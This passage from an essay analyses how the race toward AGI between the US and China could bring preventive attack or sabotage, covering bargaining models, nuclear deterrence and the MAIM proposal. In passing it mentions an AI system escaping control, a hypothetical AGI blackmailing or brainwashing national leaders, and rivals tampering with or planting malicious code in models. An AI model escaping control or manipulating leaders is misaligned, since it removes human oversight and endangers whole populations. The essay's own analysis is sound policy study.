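The strategy supports Brundage's argument. A government that believes it is in a race has ordered its forces to hurry, and has given testing a lower priority as a result. The strategy also suggests that his first premise is stronger than necessary. Hegseth expects the race to continue "for the foreseeable future" and describes no finish line or single decisive prize, so the fear of falling steadily behind seems to be enough to make a government hurry.

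The argument's last step, that unreliable systems then reach the armed forces, is plausible but unproven. Testing required by law remains in place, and a newer model may make fewer mistakes than the one it replaces. The risk also depends heavily on the use, since a fault in software that drafts routine documents does little harm, but the same fault in Agent Network could contribute to a wrongful strike. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the department for measuring success by how quickly it adopts AI and not by how reliable the AI is. This is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", but none of the measures in the unclassified strategy tracks how often a system fails.

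China could also misread the strategy. Hegseth tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", an instruction aimed at slow procurement offices. A Chinese planner might take it as a sign that the United States expects a war soon, and the natural response would be for China to cut testing too.

### The case for a secure lead

Defenders of these policies argue that a secure American lead makes war less likely, because a rival will not start a war it expects to lose. A wide lead could also allow more caution. In the example above, if a state's chance of winning is already 0.95 and hurrying would raise it only to 0.98, the state gains 3 and loses 12 by hurrying, so it is better off testing.

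Leaders, however, seldom feel secure enough to slow down. In his strategy, Hegseth asserts that the United States is ahead in military AI and orders it to go faster anyway. Brundage writes that a lead may not last, because AI companies are years away from being able to stop skilled state hackers from stealing their models. Even a lasting lead deters only a state that would rather wait than fight now, and a state that expects to grow weaker may prefer to fight now.

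Some recent evidence supports the claim that controls buy time. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Z.AI missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. The new chip rule could delay it further, into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. These are delays of months, though, and companies adapt. On 23 November Z.AI released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models around three or four times its size.

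Controls can also make a rival harder to observe. Brundage warns that if China builds a separate chip industry, outsiders may find it harder to track computing power, and both sides will have less reason to negotiate. Poorer visibility is a problem for Kreps's argument that a fast race would be safer, which assumes that governments can see roughly how much computing power their rivals use. The November rule partly offsets this by making overseas data centres identify their Chinese users, which should give Washington a clearer view of the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, though not of chips inside China.

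### Military responses and economic retaliation

Press reports on the chip rule, the Chinese draft and the distillation dispute describe protests, threats and further restrictions, but no military response. Trump still planned to meet Xi in the week he tightened the chip controls.

Economic retaliation can still count as escalation if at least one side regards it as significant. The November chip rule qualifies because China's commerce ministry described it as a matter of sovereignty and security. Chinese countermeasures that hurt American industry would also qualify. The Chinese draft is a doubtful case because Beijing describes it as routine and its practical effect on the United States looks small.

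Economic escalation can lead to war, though it usually does not. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and Japan went to war that December, partly to seize oil fields in South-East Asia before its reserves ran out. Its leaders expected the embargo to leave Japan too weak to fight if they waited. A few months' delay to a commercial AI model does not put China in that position, but controls might if Beijing expected them to leave it permanently behind in a decisive technology.

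## Preventive attack on a rival's AI programme

Karl Mueller, one of the RAND researchers who wrote *Dangerous Thresholds*, considers preventive attack the path to conflict most relevant to the race to AGI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he finds it plausible that China's leaders could feel the kind of desperation that drove Japan to war in 1941 if they were about to lose that race.

A preventive attack could involve firing missiles at data centres, chip factories or power stations, breaking into a laboratory's computers and corrupting its models, or assassinating researchers. These methods differ greatly in how much damage they do and in whether the victim can tell who was responsible. A government unwilling to bomb a rival's data centres might still try to sabotage them.

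The argument that AGI could tempt a state to attack has five premises:

1. AGI will shift power greatly towards the state that gets it first.
2. The shift is near, and the state that stands to lose can see it coming.
3. The state that stands to gain cannot make a believable promise of restraint.
4. An attack would stop the shift or delay it substantially.
5. The attacker could bear the cost, including any retaliation.

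If any of these premises is false, a well-informed government has no good reason to attack, but a government that believes the false premise can still start a war.

### A model of a power shift

In a two-period version of Fearon's bargaining model, a declining state and a rising state dispute a stake worth 1 in each period. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the stake in both periods. The declining state would win a war with probability *p* in the first period, but only *p* − *d* in the second. War costs the declining state *c*<sub>D</sub> and the rising state *c*<sub>R</sub> in whichever period they fight.

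Attacking now is worth 2*p* − *c*<sub>D</sub> to the declining state. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole stake now. In the second period the rising state will fight sooner than concede more than *p* − *d* + *c*<sub>R</sub>. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + *p* − *d* + *c*<sub>R</sub>, and the declining state attacks if

*d* > 1 − *p* + *c*<sub>D</sub> + *c*<sub>R</sub>.

With *p* at 0.7 and costs of 0.05 each, the threshold is a fall of 0.4 in the state's chance of winning. The state keeps the peace if it expects its chance to fall from 0.7 to 0.4, a fall of 0.3, but attacks if it expects its chance to fall to 0.1, a fall of 0.6.

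The attack is still wasteful, because a deal could leave both states better off. Suppose the declining state took the whole stake now and 0.4 of it later. It would get 1.4 in total instead of 1.35 from war, and the rising state would get 0.6 instead of 0.55. But once the rising state has grown strong, it will fight rather than concede more than 0.15. The deal collapses because both sides know this in advance, which is an example of a commitment problem.

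The declining state may also be unsure whether the shift will happen. If it gives the shift a probability *q*, *qd* replaces *d* in the condition. The table shows the results for a possible shift of 0.6.

| Believed chance of the shift | Value of attacking now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.45 | Peace |
| 0.8 | 1.35 | 1.27 | War |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.15 | War |

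Each state's weapons and costs are the same in every row. Only the declining state's belief varies, and the result changes from peace to war once *q* exceeds two-thirds.

The model is crude because it treats an attack as a war that settles everything, whereas a raid on data centres might gain the attacker only a year. It also leaves out the options a worried government would probably try first, such as speeding up its own research or stealing the rival's.

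The results are also very sensitive to the inputs. If the second period counted four times as much as the first, because a lead in AI lasted for decades, the threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. Nuclear weapons could raise it. If any war carried a 2 percent risk of a nuclear exchange that did each side damage worth ten times the stake, each side's expected damage from war would rise to 0.25 and the threshold to 0.8, which is more than the 0.7 the declining state has to lose. With both changes, the threshold would be 0.2. Nobody knows the right numbers, so the model is more useful for showing which beliefs matter than for estimating the chance of war.

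### Whether AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence

Mueller lists four advantages that enthusiasts expect AGI to give a state: weapons and cyberattacks that no rival could defend against, a shield against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the means to manipulate a rival's politics. If one state had all four and its rivals had none, *d* would be very large.

Fearon doubts that it would be large between states with nuclear weapons. His chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues builds on Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. An economic boom driven by AGI would not make North Korea any safer to invade.

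To remove the protection that nuclear weapons provide, AGI would have to let a state either destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a single attack or stop practically every warhead from arriving. Destroying those forces would mean finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. If an attack took 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9 percent reliable, the chance that all of them would work would be about 37 percent. Fearon also doubts that even AGI could give leaders a trustworthy estimate of that chance.

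Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even harder to build. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheap. Even if defences could stop every missile, a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's territory and hide them there. Fearon points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

A threatened state could also adapt without having AGI itself. It could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks more thoroughly, or keep missile submarines in lakes such as Baikal and Qinghai, where enemy navies cannot follow them.

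Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reach a similar conclusion in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, arguing that even a 95 percent effective first strike would be a gamble. Against 600 warheads, for example, it would leave 30. They think cyberattacks on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. They also accept that very fast progress in AI could leave rivals too little time to adapt. This seems to be the most serious gap in the case for continued deterrence, because Fearon's countermeasures work only if a state has time to build them.

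Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but he thinks it is pointless to plan around an AGI with unlimited powers. He argues that anyone who expected one should want to destroy AGI research everywhere, because nobody could trust even their own government with such a system.

He also expects AGI to matter in fights over smaller stakes. Better targeting could help China disable American forces near Taiwan early in a war. But he compares a conflict between nuclear powers over vital interests to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can prevail over one with a better army. In the model, *p* depends partly on how much each side cares about the stake, which AGI does not directly change.

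If Fearon is right, the argument for a preventive attack is hard to make. A nuclear arsenal already protects a state against conquest, and it is hard to see why a government would risk nuclear war over a much smaller loss, such as export markets. Taiwan is a difficult case between these two, because Beijing regards the island as a vital interest and an American lead in AI might put it permanently out of reach without threatening China's survival.

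### What leaders believe

Leaders may not accept Fearon's reasoning. Mueller argues that their beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close it is or what it would actually do. A government that wrongly expects a rival to neutralise its nuclear forces has the same motive to attack as one that expects this correctly. In the table above, this is the difference between *q* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.8.

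A set of RAND exercises gives some evidence that beliefs affect advice in this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants who faced the same scenario recommended different US responses to the development of an AGI because they disagreed about what it would do. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. However, an aggressive response need not be a military one, and people in an exercise do not have to live with the consequences of their advice.

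Governments can also attribute private companies' work to a rival state. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint*. A breakthrough that an American laboratory considered a commercial product might therefore look to Beijing like a government weapons project.

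Disbelief in superintelligence has probably made preventive attack less likely so far. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, leaving them unprepared for its dangers but also less inclined to start a war over it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from IAPS, an American AI policy think tank, notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, an American breakthrough could take China by surprise. Even good spying might not help, because it is easier to find out what a laboratory is doing than to predict how an unprecedented technology will change the balance of power.

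A government that does not expect the shift will not attack to prevent it, but each advance in AI makes the shift harder to dismiss. A government that changed its mind late would have less time to check its fears or negotiate.

Even a government that believes in AGI might decide to wait. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies do the research first, then steal or copy what they learn and rely on being better at applying the technology. In that case, an attack would destroy research that China hoped to benefit from. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

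### Whether the leading state could promise restraint

The commitment premise is stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that a rival might not believe an American promise to leave it alone, partly because the power shift itself weakens any penalty for breaking the promise. In the paper's numerical example, a rising state that had promised to concede 0.4 of the later stake could gain up to 0.35 by breaking its promise, so a public pledge would hold only if the penalty for breaking it were greater than 0.35. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if they benefited. Foreign governments would have few ways to punish a country that AI had made far stronger than all of them.

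The other reason is that intentions change. A president who sincerely promises restraint will leave office, and the next one may want something different. Leaders may also become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Nobody has ever held that much power, so a rival has no record from which to judge how they would use it.

However, a promise does not have to be fully believable to prevent an attack. To attack, China's leaders would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten China's survival. Suppose they give the first a 0.9 chance of being true, and each of the others a 0.9 chance if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all three are true is then about 0.73, which in the example is high enough for them to attack. If reassurance lowered only the last figure, from 0.9 to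 0.8, the combined chance would fall to about 0.65, and they would wait.

The reassurance may not need to be permanent either, because a rival that expects to catch up within ten years needs to feel safe only until then.

### What an attack could achieve, and at what cost

States have attacked their rivals' weapons programmes before. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three targeted countries had nuclear weapons. States have been more cautious with major powers. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, before its first test, and decided against it. Soviet officials raised the idea again in 1969, when China had a small arsenal, but the Soviet Union did not attack.

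The raids on Iraq and Syria also had different results. Syria did not rebuild its reactor, but Iraq continued its nuclear work in secret, greatly expanded it, and was still pursuing a bomb when the Gulf War began a decade after the raid.

An AI programme is probably a harder target than a reactor. A reactor is a single large building that takes years to replace, whereas the leading American companies spread their work over many data centres. A developer can also store copies of a trained model elsewhere, and researchers who survive an attack still know how they built it. Mueller doubts that a few strikes with few casualties could cripple the American AI industry. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would do enough damage.

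An operation small enough to conceal may therefore achieve little, while one large enough to stop a major AI programme would be obvious to a nuclear-armed rival. This trade-off is probably the weakest point in the argument for attacking. It would matter less if progress depended on one or two enormous data centres, or if a delay of a few months were enough for the attacker to take the lead.

Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to avoid an unfavourable shift in power. The example supports them only in part, because President Kennedy considered an air strike on the Soviet missiles but chose a naval blockade and a negotiated settlement, which included a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The crisis is evidence that leaders will run nuclear risks over a shift in power, but also that they look for an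 alternative to attacking.

### How likely a preventive attack is

The fullest study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash. They identified variables that affect the risk and applied them to three scenarios. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

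Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables in issue 430 of the newsletter *Import AI* (Clark, 2025). They are the nature of the expected shift in power, how well the available preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and whether leaders consider conflict with the rival inevitable. The first three correspond roughly to premises of the argument above. The fourth is an addition, because the two-period model assumes that the rising state will use its strength against the declining one. Around 1900, for example, Britain did not fight to stop the United States from becoming the stronger power, partly because British leaders no longer expected a war with it.

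One possible explanation for the finding about monopolies is that a state with AGI has more to gain from fighting now, because it would probably win, even though the state that is losing the race appears to have more to fear. In the model, a state attacks if the expected fall in its chance of winning a war exceeds a threshold. A state without AGI that is evenly matched with its rival might expect its chance to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. That fall of 0.4 is below its threshold of 0.6, so it waits. A state that already has AGI might expect its chance to fall from 0.9 to 0.5 as its rival catches up. The fall is also 0.4, but the threshold is only 0.2, so it attacks.

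This explanation depends on how long the advantage lasts. If the second period counted four times as much as the first, both states would attack. The explanation also assumes that having AGI makes a state more likely to win a war, which Fearon disputes for wars against nuclear-armed rivals. Still, the finding suggests that Washington should worry about its own temptation to attack as well as China's, since the United States is more likely to get AGI first.

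According to the passages that Clark quotes, a preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. How fast AGI spreads through a country's economy and armed forces therefore matters as well as when it arrives. A state that is behind can hope to catch up if the process takes years, but it may conclude that it has to act at once if AI systems improve themselves and quickly change the military balance. The RAND researchers accept that leaders who feared destruction and thought they could strike without causing a general war "might roll the iron dice".

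"Low" is a judgment based on scenarios, not a numerical estimate. No state has ever had AGI, so there is no historical record for calculating a rate. The judgment fits the caution that governments showed towards China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. But even a small probability of war between the United States and China would be a serious danger, because both have nuclear weapons.

### Three ways to avert an attack

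Mueller divides the ways of averting an attack into three approaches, which he calls protect and preempt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward.

**Protect and preempt** means making an attack unlikely to succeed. A state can defend its data centres, hide them, harden them against damage, or build enough spare capacity to recover quickly. Most of the expense comes in advance, and some measures slow the state's own research. An attacker can also look for anything left exposed. If an attack costs little, as a cyberattack might, even a small chance of success may make it worth trying. Mueller includes attacks on the rival's offensive forces in this approach, but warns that such attacks could start a major war.

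A **threaten-and-respond** strategy tries to deter attacks by threatening punishment. American and Chinese nuclear weapons probably deter large attacks on either country's AI industry, but a threat of nuclear retaliation for minor sabotage is hard to believe. A threat to respond in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it might gladly sacrifice its own AI programme to destroy the leader's. Punishment also requires the victim to know who attacked it. Some strategists would go further and make the threat of sabotage a standing policy.

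**Reassure and reward** means making peace more attractive. Mueller's examples include joint research, technology exchange, openness about AI projects, and even deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure vulnerable to attack. Rewards work best when they last only as long as the other side behaves well. He expects this approach to be more promising for other countries than for the United States and China, at least in the near term.

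These approaches can conflict. A state cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion, but it also makes the rival more capable. Mueller therefore favours measures that help one approach without undermining the others, such as getting better at tracing attacks. Spare capacity is another such measure, since a backup data centre threatens nobody. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop this idea into a strategy modelled on the steps that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough that a rival has little to gain by attacking it.

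The obstacle is that private companies own most of that industry. A company in a race has little reason to pay for duplicate facilities whose main benefit is to make war less likely, so the government would probably have to fund or require them.

Mueller also advises the leading state not to exaggerate how much AGI will increase its military power. In the model, each exaggeration raises the rival's estimate of *q* or *d*. But governments have only limited control over the message, because AI companies have a strong incentive to make large claims to investors.

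Clark sees a dilemma because policymakers need to understand how powerful AI could become, but the RAND findings imply that those who do may be more willing to attack. Officials who know little about AI cannot tell a rival's real breakthrough from an empty boast, so keeping them ignorant would be a poor solution. Policymakers could instead learn both parts of the argument, including Fearon's reasons for thinking a nuclear-armed state could survive a rival's AGI.

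## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

The best-known plan for making the threat of sabotage a standing policy is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

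"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. A state that saw a rival racing for sole possession would therefore disable the project before it was finished. If every state expects this, none should think a bid for dominance is worth starting.

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a government may have to attack a rival that has not yet attacked anyone, because MAIM works through prevention, whereas mutual assured destruction (MAD) relies on retaliation and gives a government no need to use its weapons unless it is attacked.

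### The ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder:

1. Spies find out what the rival's laboratories are doing.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly damage the project, for example by tampering with a model during training.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centres.
5. The state threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

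A state would start with milder actions and escalate only if the rival carried on. A similar list from IAPS also includes assassinating researchers and exploding a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere, where its electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the United States.

Hendrycks and colleagues say the ladder describes what states can already do, and that MAIM is the default condition of a race between AI powers. They advise governments on how to keep that condition stable, and do not call for attacks now. They recommend that governments tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage and how the response would escalate. Governments should also improve their means of disabling data centres by cyberattack, so that they are less likely to need bombs, and build their own data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Eventually, governments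 should accept inspections.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, could not tell whether the paper was mainly offering a description or advice, and a defender of the paper who replied below their article accepted that this "could have been clearer". The defender described large AI projects as currently easy to watch and cripple, and advised states to keep them that way even if developers learn to hide or bury them. States might sabotage each other's projects whatever anyone recommends, but encouraging them could still be a mistake.

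### Seeing a dangerous project

Satellites and radar can usually detect a nuclear missile attack within minutes, but under MAIM a state has to recognise a dangerous research project before it produces anything. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists this difficulty among the first limits of the nuclear analogy.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) are more confident. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, they argue that the most advanced models need data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and that security at most laboratories is too lax to keep out a well-funded intelligence service.

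In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold replies that chips and buildings are an unreliable guide to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, partly because it needed much less infrastructure than leading American models. Arnold also imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and the US government mistaking this for a rush to build superintelligence. More spying might prevent such a mistake, but a spy who can tell how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal its methods, and the laboratory's government cannot know which the spy came to do.

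Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government that has promised to attack based on its intelligence needs more accurate intelligence than one that has made no such promise.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspectors to detect. It would have to threaten something else, such as the rival's other industries, until the rival let the inspectors in, and states have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

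### Agreeing on what counts as dangerous

The main red line Hendrycks and colleagues suggest is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and build their successors without human help. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. He expects this to take months to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to intervene.

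MIRI considers this line too late and too blurred. The decisive advantage could be the next step after a recursion, so there is almost no margin for error. AI also takes over research gradually. Suppose AI systems do 80 percent of a laboratory's research one year and 90 percent the next. A rival could not tell when the laboratory crossed the line, and the laboratory might not know either. A developer can also get closer to automated research without aiming for it, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too.

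Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter even if it is vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. IAPS points out that Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, and the uncertainty makes it more careful.

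These examples are of limited help, because a blackout or a jet in NATO airspace is easy to recognise and only the response is uncertain. With a recursion, the two governments might disagree about whether anything had happened.

MIRI would draw the line earlier, at things outsiders can count, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. This would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go further and propose that states halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines may be necessary, but think states need transparency, backed by the threat of sabotage, to enforce them.

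### Disabling the project

A nuclear deterrent can work even if most of the warheads fail, because a few are enough to destroy several cities. Sabotage has to be much more thorough, because an AI project may continue if one large data centre and a copy of the model survive.

MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a determined state. Developers monitor training closely and can restore an earlier saved version of a model if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. Abecassis reports that in two series of tabletop exercises, which he acknowledges are a small sample, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both countries but stopped neither. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither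 country could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the AI industry is fragile. They believe a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years, and that a developer trying to protect itself against every kind of attack would fall behind in research. IAPS suggests that China could use an easier method. It could plant malicious code in American models, or merely claim that it had, and the US military might then be unable to trust them.

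Sabotage can probably delay a project, but the threat of delay may not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that halts its AI programme loses about as much as it would if a rival destroyed the programme, so it may as well race and hope to succeed.

Suppose the leading state values dominance at 100 and the loss of its AI programme at −20, and sabotage works 90 percent of the time. The expected value of racing is then 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8. Abandoning the whole programme is worth −20, so the state races, as Rehman and colleagues predict.

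Hendrycks and Khoja, however, would aim the threat at especially risky research, so the state could keep the rest of its programme. If the state loses only 5 by giving up a recursion, it does better by holding back. But in this example the threat deters only if sabotage works more than 87.5 percent of the time. At 80 percent, racing is worth 4 and holding back is worth minus 5, so the state races.

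### Avoiding a war

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state could sabotage a nuclear-armed rival safely. They point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of threat as proof that vague warnings work. If it deters attacks on American infrastructure in general, it should also deter the attacks that the MAIM ladder includes on power stations supplying American data centres.

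The ladder is supposed to reduce the danger by letting a state begin with small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state can use an early, limited attack to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. But the victim of covert sabotage may mistake it for a software fault and miss the warning. An attack obvious enough to be recognized as a warning is also more likely to provoke retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM does not require attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a state no matter who might carry it out. This is true of the original decision to race, but after an attack, a victim that does not know who was responsible cannot tell whose red line it crossed and might retaliate against the wrong country.

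Governments now treat AI training as ordinary business and would treat a missile strike on a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They want governments to regard a bid for sole control as aggression, and sabotage of such a bid as self-defence. Norms may well move that way, but each government could sincerely believe that the other was the one seeking sole control.

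They would also treat a rival that protects its data centres while refusing transparency as belligerent. This inference is risky because a state whose rival has announced a policy of sabotage has an innocent reason to protect itself.

### Making the threat believable

A threat of nuclear retaliation is fairly believable because the state making it would already have been attacked. Under MAIM, a state must choose to risk war before it has been harmed. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Washington could make China's threat even less believable by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage. The paper's defender considers this option plausible but destabilising.

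Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack. The threat of sabotage would then fail when it was most needed.

Washington could also ignore a believable threat. IAPS notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and that Washington might wrongly assume China was bluffing again. Escalating step by step would show that China was serious, since each step carries a risk that a bluffer would avoid.

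In an analysis for IAPS, Oscar Delaney estimates how likely deterrence by sabotage is to work. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that, if so, China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The estimates are one researcher's judgments, and lowering or raising each by ten percentage points would change the result to 15 or 39 percent. Even the higher figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that MAIM is the default.

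States could also end up sabotaging each other without deterring anything. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as players in a game played once. Cooperation gives the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. This supports the prediction that rivals would attack each other's projects, but not the hope that the threat alone would deter them.

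### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy would make the American AI industry hard to cripple, whereas supporters of MAIM would leave it exposed. The strategy also calls for ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they develop. It aims to avoid a disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders, rather than to win the race or slow it.

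Its great advantage is that Washington could adopt it alone. It requires no agreed red line, no trust in Beijing, and no exact knowledge of how advanced Chinese AI is.

Suppose a rival values stopping an American lead at 50 and would lose 20 by attacking. If the attack has a 60 percent chance of working, it is worth 30 − 20 = 10. If backup data centres reduce the chance to 30 percent, the attack is worth 15 − 20 = −5, and the rival does better by not attacking. But if the rival is frightened enough to value stopping the lead at 100, the attack is worth 30 − 20 = 10 again, even with a 30 percent chance of working.

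Resilience therefore does least to restrain the most frightened government. It might even add to that government's fear, because a state planning to seize dominance would also protect its data centres. Weapons that can counter a rival's AI-enabled forces raise the same suspicion if they are also useful in an attack.

### Mutual restraint

Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important element is resilience across society, including better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and protection for AI infrastructure.

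The plan rests on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that neither country gets a sudden chance to impose its will. Even a brilliant discovery takes time to test and turn into products. He is more worried about separate dangers, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or an AI system escaping control. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little about most of these.

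A preventive attack has much less purpose if progress is gradual. But if recursive self-improvement produces a sudden jump, the promises would be hardest to keep when they mattered most. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change leaders' calculations.

He also admits that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, which is Fearon's commitment problem again. The investment Mazarr recommends could make matters worse, because Beijing would see the United States continuing to race and would have reason to do the same.

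*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how hard it could be to stop racing. Its model resembles the earlier example of two states that both hurry at the expense of testing. In the model, cooperation is more stable when the perceived risks are larger, and it requires common knowledge of those risks. States may therefore do better to start with the shared dangers that Mazarr suggests cooperating on, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, than with a general promise of restraint.

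### Whether the threat reduces miscalculation

MAIM could prevent some inadvertent escalation. A government may not realise how much its research frightens a rival, just as Washington misjudged China's reaction in Korea in 1950. It would help if rivals warned each other clearly which projects would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja add that without an agreed escalation ladder, a frightened state might go straight to a larger attack.

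But the threat also creates a new way to make a mistake, because a government has to decide on incomplete evidence whether its rival has crossed the line. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and intelligence agencies recognise 90 percent of these but also wrongly flag 10 percent of the harmless projects. They would raise 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so about two in three alarms would be false. Even so, a government would attack on every alarm if it thought missing a real bid was more than about twice as bad as attacking a harmless project.

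Hendrycks and colleagues describe a rival's successful bid for AI dominance as a threat to national survival. On that premise, governments are under pressure to act on weak evidence. Starting with minor sabotage makes each mistake less harmful, but it also makes mistakes more common because governments require less proof before acting.

Each side's fear that the other will make a mistake adds to the danger. Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and the AI Frontiers article describes a spiral of mutual fear like the one in Schelling's burglary.

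Governments could tell each other which research would alarm them without threatening to sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja would probably object that such a warning is easy to ignore, and Fearon's account of bluffing supports that objection. Still, as long as governments cannot inspect each other's projects, a standing threat of sabotage seems more likely to increase the risk of miscalculation than to reduce it.

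## AI in military intelligence and decision support

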